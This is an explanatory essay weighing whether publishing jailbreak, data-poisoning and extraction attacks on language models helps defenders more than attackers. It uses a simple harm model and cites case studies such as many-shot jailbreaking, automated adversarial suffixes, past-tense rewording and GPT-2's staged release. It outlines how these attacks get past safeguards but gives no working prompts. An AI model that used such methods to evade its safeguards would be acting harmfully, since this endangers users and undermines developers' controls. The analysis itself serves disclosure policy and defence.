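# Does publishing an attack on an AI model help defenders more than attackers?

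## What is being claimed, and how to test it

A sizeable research field looks for unintended failures in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It mostly produces attack papers, which are papers or blog posts whose main result is a way to make an AI system fail or misbehave. Anyone can read them, including people who want to abuse the systems they describe. The researchers who publish attack papers generally argue that this work helps the people defending AI systems more than it helps attackers.

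Three kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its makers trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. Training-data extraction means using particular prompts to make a model reproduce parts of its training data, which may include private information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines all three in much the same way.

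Universities, AI companies and, to a lesser extent, governments do this work. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a jailbreak that worked on the company's own models and on its competitors'. A research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute supported *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), and staff of the American and British AI institutes helped write the NIST taxonomy. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 review articles on AI security by main contribution, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance is larger at computer security conferences (189 to 90) than at AI conferences (332 to 297). Citations in reviews are a rough sample, and the count includes topics such as face recognition as well as language models. Zhang's explanation is that attacks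 are easier to publish, because an attack needs to work only once, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against everything they can think of. Researchers therefore have a career interest in attack papers, and they also judge whether publication does more good than harm.

People who favour publishing attacks usually make a short case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons: sophisticated attackers probably use similar techniques already, defenders need the information to improve their systems, and organisations make better choices when they know a system's weak points. Others add that a paper changes little because attackers lack something other than knowledge, such as skill or materials. These arguments rest on three assumptions, each of which could be true of one attack and false of another: that attackers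 would get the attack anyway, that lack of knowledge isn't what holds them back, and that defenders can use the warning.

### How much to release, and when

"Publishing" covers very different acts. The least a researcher can release is a notice that a flaw exists. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in ordinary software, has issued such notices since July 2025. Willis (2025), announcing the policy, wrote that the team would name the company, the product and the relevant dates about a week after reporting a flaw, and would withhold all technical detail until the disclosure deadline. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed more than two dozen unfixed flaws in Apple's image-handling software. So even a bare notice arguably gives a skilled attacker a small hint about where to look.

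Describing an attack reveals more. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the exact wording, because publishing it could give attackers "operational uplift" "without commensurate research benefit". Uplift here means the extra ability to do harm that someone gains from a publication.

The next level of disclosure is the full method. *BreakFun* (2025) supplies everything a reader needs to re-implement its results, and withholds only runnable attack code and uncensored harmful outputs. Withholding the code hides nothing essential from a competent reader and delays them by perhaps some days, but it may stop someone who cannot program. Publishing code removes most of that work. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) came with a benchmark and evaluation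 code under permissive licences. The paper states that both are meant for defensive research, but this does little to prevent other uses. The last level is working inputs, which anyone can paste into a chat window. They are the easiest material to use and often also the easiest for a model's maker to block, since the maker can search for the exact text.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of one family of attacks, found that some papers release code openly, some delay it and some include a statement on disclosure. It called for a more uniform norm. In the related field of AI agents that carry out hacking, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reports that 27 of 54 papers released their source code or prompts. The papers that withheld them took no other concrete precaution.

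When to publish is a separate choice, and computer security has long had names for the options. Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a flaw at once. The product's maker typically hears nothing beforehand, or has less than a day to act, according to *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the organisation that has handled software flaws the longest. Supporters argue that users deserve to know what they are running and can press the maker for a fix.

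Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay, called the embargo. Project Zero's embargo is normally 90 days. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher may still publish when the embargo ends. CERT/CC prefers this arrangement. Coordinated disclosure doesn't determine how much the researcher publishes, which may be the full exploit or only an outline.

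Silence means that the finder tells nobody. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on the results of silence are hard to find, since the flaws are hidden by definition. Anyone comparing publication with silence therefore has to guess at most of what silence leads to.

### A simple model

The following model, made for this report, illustrates how much the answer depends on each assumption. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real attack paper.

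Let *c* be the share of would-be attackers who would know the attack even without the paper. Let *u1* be the chance that one of them can carry it out, and *u2* the chance that someone who learns it from the paper can. Let *r* be the share of harm prevented by defences the paper prompts. Assume every successful attacker does the same damage.

If the researcher stays silent, harm is proportional to *c·u1*. If the researcher publishes, everyone has the attack, and harm before any new defence is proportional to *c·u1* + (1 − *c*)*u2*. Defences then leave a fraction (1 − *r*) of it. Publishing therefore beats silence when

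*r* > (1 − *c*)*u2* / (*c·u1* + (1 − *c*)*u2*)

The right-hand side is the newcomers' share of all the harm that would follow publication if nobody responded. Defences have to remove at least as much harm as the newcomers add.

Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, each with a 50% chance of success once they have the attack. If 80 of them would have it anyway (*c* = 0.8), 40 attacks succeed if it stays unpublished, and 50 if it is published and defences don't change. New defences must then bring the number below 40, a cut of more than a fifth, for publication to help defenders more. If only 20 would have it anyway (*c* = 0.2), the numbers are 10 and 50, so new defences must prevent more than 80% of the successful attacks, which few fixes of any kind achieve.

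If *c* stays at 0.2 but newcomers are a tenth as likely to succeed as the people who already had the attack, there are still 10 successes without publication. Publication adds 80 newcomers with a 5% chance each, or 4 more successes, so the bar drops from 0.8 to 4/14, about 0.29.

Each symbol stands for one of the disputed assumptions. "Attackers would get it anyway" is a claim that *c*, the chance that attackers would have the same knowledge without the publication, is high. The bottleneck argument, "Knowledge is not what they lack", is a claim about *u2*. "Defenders can use the warning" is a claim about *r*. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists similar factors for AI research in general, without a formula.

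A bottleneck lowers the bar only if it stops newcomers more than it stops people who would have had the attack anyway. Suppose the difficulty of obtaining laboratory materials cuts everyone's chance of success from 50% to 5%. With *c* = 0.8, silence then leads to 4 successes and publication to 5, so there is much less harm in total, but the bar is still a fifth. It is often plausible that a bottleneck stops newcomers more, since someone able to discover a jailbreak probably has other skills too. But *u2* also depends on what the researcher releases. A paper with working inputs raises it towards *u1*, while a bare description leaves it low.

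### The private report as the alternative

Comparing publication with silence is a weak test, because a researcher who decides against publishing can still tell the system's maker, who may fix the flaw without the public hearing of it. Some makers pay for such private reports. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all of the program's test questions on biological risks, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

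Suppose a private report alone removes half the harm. With *c* = 0.8 and equal chances of success, the 40 successes under silence become 20. Publishing starts from 50, so to do better than the private report, the defences in place after publication, including the maker's own fix, must remove more than 0.6 of the harm. The table shows both comparisons.

| Share who would have the attack anyway (*c*) | Newcomers' chance of success, relative to the others' | *r* needed to beat silence | *r* needed to beat a private report that halves the harm |
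|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | equal | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | equal | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | one tenth | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | no newcomers | 0 | 0.50 |

Attack papers tend to omit the comparison in the last row, between publishing an attack and reporting it privately to the model's maker. If every attacker already has the attack, publishing it cannot do worse than staying silent. But to be better than a private report, publishing must still lead to more defence than the maker would have managed alone.

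The 0.6 can also be read another way. Suppose the maker's fix halves everyone's chance of success, including newcomers'. Publication then leads to 25 successes, compared with 20 without it, so the further defences it prompts must prevent more than a fifth of those 25 for publication to help defenders. That threshold is the same as before, but the maker's fix is now credited to the private report, and only the further defences count in favour of publication. In the many-shot case, Anthropic briefed other developers privately and put mitigations on its own systems before the post appeared, so the benefit of publishing was whatever other people did afterwards. One defence Anthropic had tested by then cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

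All this assumes that somebody reads the private report and acts on it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI product companies they examined had no channel for reporting flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model processes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) also describes the norms for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI as far behind those in software security.

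The large developers are not always easy to reach either. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two reports to Anthropic's user-safety address, in April and May 2026, that received no meaningful feedback. Eventually one employee whom the researchers had emailed directly promised to pass the details on. OpenAI's support staff did forward the findings to the responsible teams. Some researchers never send a report. *ADVERSA* was published without notice to any company, on the ground that its techniques were already widely known. If nobody acts on a report, it removes no harm, and the last column of the table becomes the same as the one before it.

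### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is time. It treats *c* as a fixed number, but even if 80% of attackers would have an attack within two years, almost none of them may have it this month. Publication makes it available to all of them today, while defences take time to build. In one thought experiment in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), the researchers know that attackers will need at least nine months to find the flaw and at least a year to turn it into a weapon, but not whether they ever will. Whether publication is wise then depends heavily on what the maker can do in those months. Earlier formal work on software flaws, which *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) summarises, treats timing as a game in which a coordinator decides how long to withhold a flaw and the maker decides when to ship a fix. In this game, neither immediate disclosure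 nor secrecy is the best policy.

The formula also gives every attacker equal weight, though one competent group seeking a biological weapon may matter more than a thousand people who want a chatbot to swear. If that group would learn the attack only from the paper, publication could do serious harm even when *c* is high. Weighting each attacker by the damage they could do would fix this in principle, but the weights would be guesses, and changing a single one could change the answer.

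The inequality also leaves out scientific value, as does the framework of Shevlane and Dafoe, who deliberately set aside the benefits of publication unrelated to security. An attack can teach researchers how a model works, and publishing the method lets others check whether the result is real. These benefits could justify a paper that fails the inequality if the possible harm is small, but they would have to be very large if the possible harm is catastrophic.

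## The case for publishing, as attack papers make it

The reasons attack papers give for publishing have changed little since 2023. Most appear in two early texts, an academic paper from July 2023 and Anthropic's April 2024 post on many-shot jailbreaking. The arguments that don't depend on what attackers already know are generally stronger.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the very long inputs that newer models accept. Anthropic wanted a fix as soon as possible but had found the attack hard to stop. Training the model to refuse only delayed the attack, because a longer input still succeeded. Screening and changing the input worked better. Anthropic hoped that if it published the attack, a wider group of researchers would find a fix faster than its own staff and the developers it had already briefed. This argument concerns *r*, the share of harm that new defences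 prevent, and it favours publishing even over a private report. It is strong when the maker is struggling to find a fix, but weak when the maker could finish a patch alone in a week.

Anthropic had also already shared the details in confidence with academics and competing AI companies, and it wanted to "foster a culture where exploits like this are openly shared" among developers and researchers. The earlier sharing is an odd reason to publish, since many of the people best placed to build a fix already had the details. Encouraging openness is a better reason, because a company that admits a flaw in its own model makes it easier for rivals to do the same. But that benefit comes from future disclosures, which the inequality for a single attack doesn't include, and a closed mailing list could probably provide most of it.

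Another reason was that others would probably find the attack soon, if they hadn't already, because it was very simple and researchers had studied shorter versions. This is a claim about *c*, the share of attackers who would have the attack anyway. It supports publishing the attack over staying silent, but not over reporting it privately.

Finally, Anthropic did not think that the models of 2024 "yet pose truly catastrophic risks". Future models might, so developers should deal with jailbreaks beforehand. Severity doesn't appear in the inequality, because if each success does ten times the damage, the harms from silence and publication both grow tenfold. Severity matters here only because it changes over time.

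In one case from the opening model, 80 of 100 would-be attackers would have the attack anyway, and half of those who have it succeed. If all 100 have it in a later period, and each success then does ten times the damage, silence leads to 40 units of damage now and 500 later. Publication leads to 50 now, if defences come too late for the first period, and 500 later minus whatever they prevent. The 10 extra units are worth accepting if the new defences prevent just 2% of the later damage. But if each success already does ten times the damage today, publication adds 100 units now, and the defences must again prevent 20%. The same change raises the share of those 500 units that they must prevent to do better than a private report that halves the later damage, from 52% to 70%. Publishing early therefore adds little damage compared with what it could prevent, provided that a defence against the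 early attack still works on the later model.

For the strongest models, the period when publishing an attack risked little harm seems to be over. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) takes as settled a company's report that its model, when told to, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Jailbreaking such a model may yield working attack tools. Anthropic's post allowed for this by tying its reason for publishing to the models of its day. Authors can still give that reason for attacks on small open-weight models, but not for attacks on the most capable models of 2026.

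### "Any dedicated team"

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on *c*. The researchers automated the search for jailbreaks on small open-weight models, and the jailbreaks they found also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots. In their ethics section, they wrote that it was important to disclose the research "in full" because the techniques were straightforward to implement, had appeared in similar forms before and would be "discoverable by any dedicated team" with bad intentions. They had told the companies in advance and expected the examples in the paper to stop working, but they did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

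Zou and colleagues' own account of their research makes the phrase about dedicated teams hard to accept as it stands. Earlier attempts at automatic attacks had mostly failed, as some of the researchers behind them admitted. The closest earlier method succeeded 25% of the time on a test where the new one reached 88%, though the two methods look similar on paper. So competent researchers had looked for such an attack and missed it. Zou and colleagues suspected that earlier work had dealt with easier problems, such as fooling text classifiers, and that models had only recently become powerful enough to be worth attacking. If they were right, others would have found the attack before long, but that is little evidence of what attackers had in July 2023. Researchers who publish attacks are in the awkward position of having to persuade reviewers that an attack is new and everybody else that attackers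 practically have it already.

Zou and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't depend on others discovering the attack independently. Hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the direct harm their attack added was "small for the time being". In the inequality, this lowers *u2*, the newcomers' chance of success, if *u2* counts only what they could not have done with an older jailbreak. But it also lowers *r*, because a defence against the new attack prevents very little until defenders have dealt with the older jailbreaks too. Jailbreaks for everyday misuse still circulate, but the premise probably no longer holds for biological risks, since OpenAI would hardly pay for universal jailbreaks there if working ones were easy to find.

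Two months later, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), about another automated jailbreak tool, gave nearly the same reasons. Its authors "firmly believe in the necessity of full transparency", call their methods straightforward and "alluded to in prior literature", and think any team with enough dedication and resources could do something similar. They added test results from commercial models, in which hand-written jailbreaks came second, ahead of the automatic attack by Zou and colleagues. This was some evidence that the added harm was small, though not zero, since their own tool came first. They also consulted an institutional review board, which said they needed no approval because the study involved no human subjects. Such boards exist to protect participants, so the answer doesn't cover people whom a reader of the paper might harm. Despite the language about full transparency, only people with verified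 educational email addresses could get the jailbreaks.

*TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) makes nearly the same case. It describes its method as "relatively straightforward", points to earlier publications, says attackers could develop the method themselves given "sufficient resources and dedication", and limits working jailbreaks to verified researchers. The claim about earlier publications was truer in 2025 than in 2023, partly because of papers like these. Each attack paper raises *c* for the next one. An author who compares a new paper with the existing literature will usually find that it adds little, and this can be correct every time even though the papers together add a great deal.

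Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, defended publishing a data-poisoning attack on partly different grounds. They showed that about a hundred planted examples could make a model misjudge texts that mention a chosen phrase, and conceded that the attack got past sensible defences. They had attacked only open models and datasets, so the research itself hurt nobody. That is a good reason to run the experiment that way, but it doesn't affect what readers do with the paper. They also expected real attackers to meet obstacles, because OpenAI trained on only a small fraction of what users submitted, so planted text would probably never reach the model. This is an early bottleneck argument, but it doesn't make publication easier to justify, because the obstacle stops experienced attackers and newcomers alike.

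Their remaining reason was that they had sent advance copies to the organisations behind many popular chatbots. That makes publication safer, but doesn't show why anyone should also publish after warning those organisations privately. A better reason, which their ethics appendix doesn't list, is that they had tested defences. Filtering out suspicious examples removed half of the planted ones but also discarded 6.3% of the training data. Any developer who trains on public submissions can use that result, including those who never got an advance copy.

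### Easy to find and easy to use

Papers from 2026 still argue for publishing on the grounds that an attack is simple, but often they mean simple to use rather than simple to think of. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), about a jailbreak of an OpenAI model, argues that hiding the method would bring little security because any user who can write a prompt can carry it out. But the user has to know about the method first. Ease of use is a claim about *u2*, and it raises the bar for publishing, so the worst attacks to publish are those that are easy to use but hard to think of.

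*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), on identifying anonymous interview participants, handles a similar fact more carefully. It calls discovery by motivated attackers "plausible and potentially already underway" because the tools are widely available and the attack takes no special skill. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise calls its main idea natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. Both papers use simplicity to argue for a high *c*, but the deanonymisation paper also gives the low barrier as a reason to withhold detailed prompts, which is the other half of the inequality.

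The claim about *c* is most convincing when the attack is already circulating, because no prediction is needed. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it, and compares it with the methods of coercive control in abusive relationships. The paper argues that publication is more likely to give security researchers new ideas than to help attackers, because jailbreaks spread freely in jailbreaking communities but get little study elsewhere. This is probably right about the jailbreak itself. The comparison with coercive control may be new to attackers too, and the paper does consider that the comparison might make such jailbreaks more effective.

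### Defences need attacks to test them

People who build a defence need attacks to test whether it works. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports tests of defences on two open-weight models, once against a fixed list of harmful requests and once against an attacker who could try ten times. On one model, attacks on the best defence succeeded 9.7% of the time in the fixed test and 45% of the time when the attacker could retry. On the other, two simpler defences looked about equally good in the fixed test, at 8% and 7%, but an attacker who could retry beat one of them 31.3% of the time and the other 16.3%. A company that chose between them from the fixed results could easily have picked the worse one.

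Bayoumi and colleagues say that nearly all public jailbreak collections target undefended models, and so make any defence look better than it is. They therefore offer researchers, on request, 664 attacks that succeeded against defended models, and argue that closing this gap "helps the defender more than the attacker". This is a claim about *r*, and it holds even if attackers don't already have the attacks. It also favours publication over a private report to one maker, which wouldn't reach defence researchers elsewhere.

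The list of attacks may not be the useful part. Only 7% of the attacks that beat one defended model also worked when replayed once on the other. Bayoumi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the release gives attackers little. But the same figure suggests that it also gives little to a defender with a different model, who would again be testing against a fixed list. That defender needs a procedure for attacking adaptively. Earlier papers had already published one, and all eight full runs took about 165 hours on a single consumer graphics card. So the need to test defences is a better reason to publish methods than to publish prompts.

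Papers on attack tools make broader claims. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which attacks software that detects Android malware, released its code publicly to support reproducibility, fair benchmarking and better countermeasures. The licence forbids harmful use, but that is unlikely to deter people who write malware. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) calls the open release of its material "essential for defenders". Its authors had notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, and the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that if everyone stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. That is a persuasive argument against a general ban, but it does little to justify publishing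 any particular tool, because withholding one paper doesn't stop the field.

Not everyone who measures jailbreaks thinks that doing so requires openness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) rejects complete openness as a default, and recommends asking whether a release "merely documents a weakness" or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Reducing the effort raises *u2*, so such a release needs a larger gain in defence to justify it.

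### People who rely on the system

A private report reaches the maker of a system but not the people who use it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors that screen text for prompt injection, and includes a working attack that gets past them. Its author released the paper, code and measurements without private notice, reasoning that the weaknesses fitted limitations already in the literature, and judged publication "net protective". The paper is meant for engineers who choose and trust these detectors. It advises them to keep using the detectors but to stop treating a low risk score as a guarantee once attackers may have changed their methods. Engineers can act on that advice the same day, even if no one improves the detector. Publication therefore raises *r* in a way that a private report can't. This benefit doesn't obviously require releasing the attack code, since engineers mainly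 need to know that the detector fails and under what conditions.

Customers and regulators also need to know about attacks. Zou and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs "should limit the situations in which LLMs are applicable". If they should, a hospital can prevent harm that no available patch would prevent by deciding not to use a chatbot for some task, but only if it knows about the weakness.

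*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* extends the point to immature attacks, on the ground that defenders should know about those that will plausibly mature. Publishing may be easiest to justify here. Few readers can use an attack that barely works, so *u2* is low, and an early warning gives defenders more time to prepare than a later one would.

### Pressure on companies

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes full disclosure as traditionally a way to force defenders to act. A company that ignores an email may respond once customers and journalists can read about the flaw. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, combines this idea with private notice in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It tells developers in advance about security vulnerabilities (it counts universal jailbreaks among these), but keeps its freedom to publish, partly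 to "advance developers' accountability and incentives to remediate issues".

Pressure raises *r*, but some of its effect comes through private reports. If companies fix flaws quickly because they expect publication, private reports work well only as long as researchers sometimes publish. This is a good argument for reporting with a deadline and against signing an open-ended non-disclosure agreement. It supports publishing without notice much less, because the company then starts work on the same day as the attackers.

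There is little evidence on how well pressure works on AI companies. *Anthropic* (2026), a 5 December report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relays a researcher's claim that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its mistakes. In July, the researcher and collaborators from CERT had described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots, and the report's headline mentions a jailbreak that still works. If the claim is right, private reporting failed here, which is when publicity is supposed to help. But if the July description was public, five months of publicity hadn't led to a fix either.

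### Lessons beyond the single attack

Some authors value an attack mainly for what it reveals about how models work. Anthropic concluded that even a harmless-looking improvement, such as allowing longer inputs, can have unforeseen consequences. Zou and colleagues compared their results with the history of image recognition, where the best defences were so slow, narrow or damaging to accuracy that hardly anyone used them. They suggested looking for alternatives to repairing models after training. Lessons like these can change what developers build next, so they may raise *r* for attacks that nobody has found yet. They favour publication over a private report because they are meant for everyone who designs models, while a developer who hears about one jailbreak has most reason to fix that jailbreak.

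*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) makes this argument most explicitly. The attack rewords forbidden requests to image generators as questions about the past, and it succeeded most of the time on all three systems tested. Mukhopadhyay's explanation is that developers train models to refuse using mostly present-tense examples, so the models learn to react to the wording more than to the meaning. Any company's model trained this way should share the weakness. The attack prompts did work across systems more than half the time, so reporting the attack to only one company would have left the others exposed.

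Bayoumi and colleagues gave the fact that their attacks rarely carried over as a reason for releasing them, while Mukhopadhyay gives the fact that these attacks often did as a reason for publishing. But an attack that carries over more widely is useful to more attackers as well as more defenders. The past-tense case also raises a doubt about how far general lessons spread, because image generators still had the weakness after other researchers had published it in text models. Mukhopadhyay replies that results on text alone could not have shown that image systems were vulnerable. That is fair, but it suggests that developers may need a separate demonstration for each kind of system before they act on a general lesson.

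Mukhopadhyay proposes no defence, arguing that the safety community gains more from a prompt, well-documented report with code that others can run than from a fuller study six months later. An untested defence, the argument continues, could also make the problem look solved and draw attention to one fix too early. That worry is reasonable, given how badly the ones in the layered-defence paper did against an attacker who could retry. But it only justifies leaving a poor defence out of the paper, not publishing the attack before a good one exists. Mukhopadhyay concedes that disclosure without a defence "places the burden of mitigation on model developers". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI had notice before submission, but Mukhopadhyay had not confirmed any fixes when the paper came out with all of its jailbreak prompts.

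Publishing an attack quickly also helps attackers. If developers need four months to retrain a model and an attacker needs an afternoon to copy a prompt, immediate publication gives the attacker most of those four months to use it. A private report sent on the same day would have let the developers start just as early, so the value of speed is a much stronger reason to tell developers immediately than to tell everyone immediately.

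## The case that AI attacks are unlike software bugs

Attack papers take much of their case for publishing from computer security, where disclosure has long been respectable. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. But they object that AI researchers adopted this conclusion along with security's vocabulary, although the conditions behind it may not hold for AI. They were responding to a 2019 dispute about two language models that now look very weak.

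### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was publishing a technical paper and a much smaller model but withholding the full one because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In security, responsible disclosure means warning a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The next day, a blog post that made a case for release, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), also used a security term in its title. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker has had no time to fix.

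Neither term fitted GPT-2 well. The model did what OpenAI had built it to do, and the weakness lay in readers who might believe its output, so there was no maker to warn.

The arguments resembled those about attack papers today. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed some general risks without assessing them rigorously. It argued that this kept independent researchers from studying those risks or looking for ways to reduce them, while powerful actors could recreate them anyway. It wanted OpenAI to release the full model to academics. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit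 how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger and larger versions, pausing to study the risks and benefits. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) calls this staged release.

Grover, from the University of Washington, was a harder case because it both wrote fake news and detected it. It could tell its own articles from human ones with at least 92% accuracy. According to OpenAI's chronology of the dispute, the team at first kept the large versions to itself. Rowan Zellers, one of the researchers, later wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that they had published the code and the smaller versions, and had given the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers argued that the model wasn't yet good enough to do much damage, and that a serious adversary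 could train a bigger one, since Grover's largest version had cost only $35,000. Researchers, however, needed the model itself to study attacks and defences.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had released larger models since August. This suggests fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated, but the staged release isn't a good test of what immediate release would have done, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months before the full release.

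### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe tried to replace the borrowed conclusion with a list of factors that anyone could check for a particular field. Two of these factors concern attackers. The first is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by finding it themselves or hearing of it from each other, which is *c* in the opening model. The second is whether they can understand and apply what they read, which mostly determines *u2*, the newcomers' chance of success.

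Publication has to meet more conditions to help defenders. They have to be unaware of the problem beforehand and able to understand the warning, somebody has to work on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and it has to reach the systems or people at risk. In the model, all of this goes into *r*, the share of harm that new defences prevent. Publication has to meet these conditions one after another, so a single failure can leave *r* close to zero. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five, it would meet all of them only about a third of the time.

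Publishing an attack most helps people who can use it but could not have discovered it. Experts who would have found it anyway learn nothing new, and people without the skill to use it gain nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range of skill between these two groups a "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on the form of the release. A description of the idea helps only readers who can turn it into a working system. Code also helps people who can run a program but not write one. Releasing a trained model adds people who lack the money or computers to train their own.

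Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 people could discover an attack on their own, 200 could build it from a description, 600 could run someone else's code, and 900 could use a finished product. Publishing the idea then adds 150 potential attackers, publishing code adds 550, and publishing the finished product adds 850. If everyone who has the attack is equally likely to succeed, defences must prevent more than about 75%, 92% or 94% of the harm, respectively, for publishing to result in less harm than not publishing. For a jailbreak, the nearest thing to a finished product is a list of working prompts.

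Defenders, like attackers, benefit most from published code when they can run it but couldn't write it themselves. A release that helps more attackers may also help more defenders, though the two effects needn't be equal. A large AI company can probably reconstruct an attack from a description, so publishing the code saves its engineers a few days. A hospital that has built a chatbot on someone else's model may be unable to test it without the code.

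### Locks, pathogens and bombs

Disclosure works unusually well for software flaws because many attackers look for them anyway, and the maker can usually write a fix and copy it to millions of machines with almost no effort. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software flaws with fields where publication has different effects.

Master-key locks, where a single key opens every door in a building, are one example of a system that is hard to fix. If a researcher publishes a way to defeat them, somebody has to replace the locks door by door, and many owners will never hear of the problem or won't pay. Research on pathogens can reveal weaknesses in the human body, which nobody can redesign, and a vaccine may take years, if it comes at all. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because knowing better how to build a bomb does very little to help people survive one. Hardly anyone argues that publishing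 weapon designs would help defenders more than attackers.

These cases show that a general preference for openness can't settle the matter, because it would also recommend publishing how to build the bomb. They don't show whether AI is more like software or the bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often differs from software, since AI systems can exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which change slowly and can't be patched. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases.

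That claim is modest, since a significant fraction may be well under half, and the estimate comes from reasoning about the factors, not from counting cases. It still shifts the burden of argument. An author who says that publication generally helps defenders is generalising from software, and needs to show that the attack in question resembles a software flaw in the ways that matter.

### "Someone else will publish it soon"

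An author who expects another group to publish the same attack within months may see little point in holding it back. When OpenAI released a medium-sized GPT-2 in May 2019, its reasons included "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others". Shevlane and Dafoe think this is the wrong consideration. If every group in a field reasons this way, all of them publish, and each can truthfully say that its own paper made no difference. They suggest that authors instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

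The value of *c*, the share of would-be attackers who would get the attack anyway, depends on whether the decision covers one paper or the whole field. If one author withholds a paper, attackers can still work out the attack themselves or read about it in someone else's paper. If a rule stops the whole field from publishing it, they have to work it out themselves. Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, all equally likely to succeed, 10 would find the attack themselves and 70 more would learn it from a rival laboratory's paper. For a single author, *c* is 0.8, and publishing does less harm than withholding if defences prevent more than a fifth of the harm. For the whole field, *c* is 0.1, and defences have to prevent more than nine tenths.

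The answer to the field-wide question doesn't always favour secrecy. If 80 of the attackers would find the attack themselves, *c* is 0.8 whichever question the author asks. Security researchers have tried to measure how often software flaws are rediscovered, but an author usually has to guess the rate.

A more serious problem is that one group can't stop others from publishing the same attack. If four groups are about to publish it, a fifth that holds back loses the credit and prevents almost nothing. The first paper may then come from a group that never warned the makers of the affected models. It might be better if all five held back, but no single group can bring that about.

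Events in 2019 partly support this reply. Other groups released models larger than GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Zellers admitted that the Grover team had made its access rules "in a completely unilateral way", and expected that the next group might choose different ones. But groups did influence each other. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired the decision to share the largest Grover with researchers only. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also chose not to release the large GPT-2 when it published a demonstration based on the smaller versions.

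The reply seems right for an author who knows of a specific rival paper and roughly when it will appear. It is much weaker when the author only assumes that somebody will publish soon, since that is easy to assume and nobody checks it afterwards. It also doesn't help conference organisers, funders or large AI companies, who set rules for many authors at once and so should ask the field-wide question. Even an author who can't stop the others can wait a few months. The delay helps if the makers use it, and OpenAI defended its own decision as a way to gain time, not as a permanent secret.

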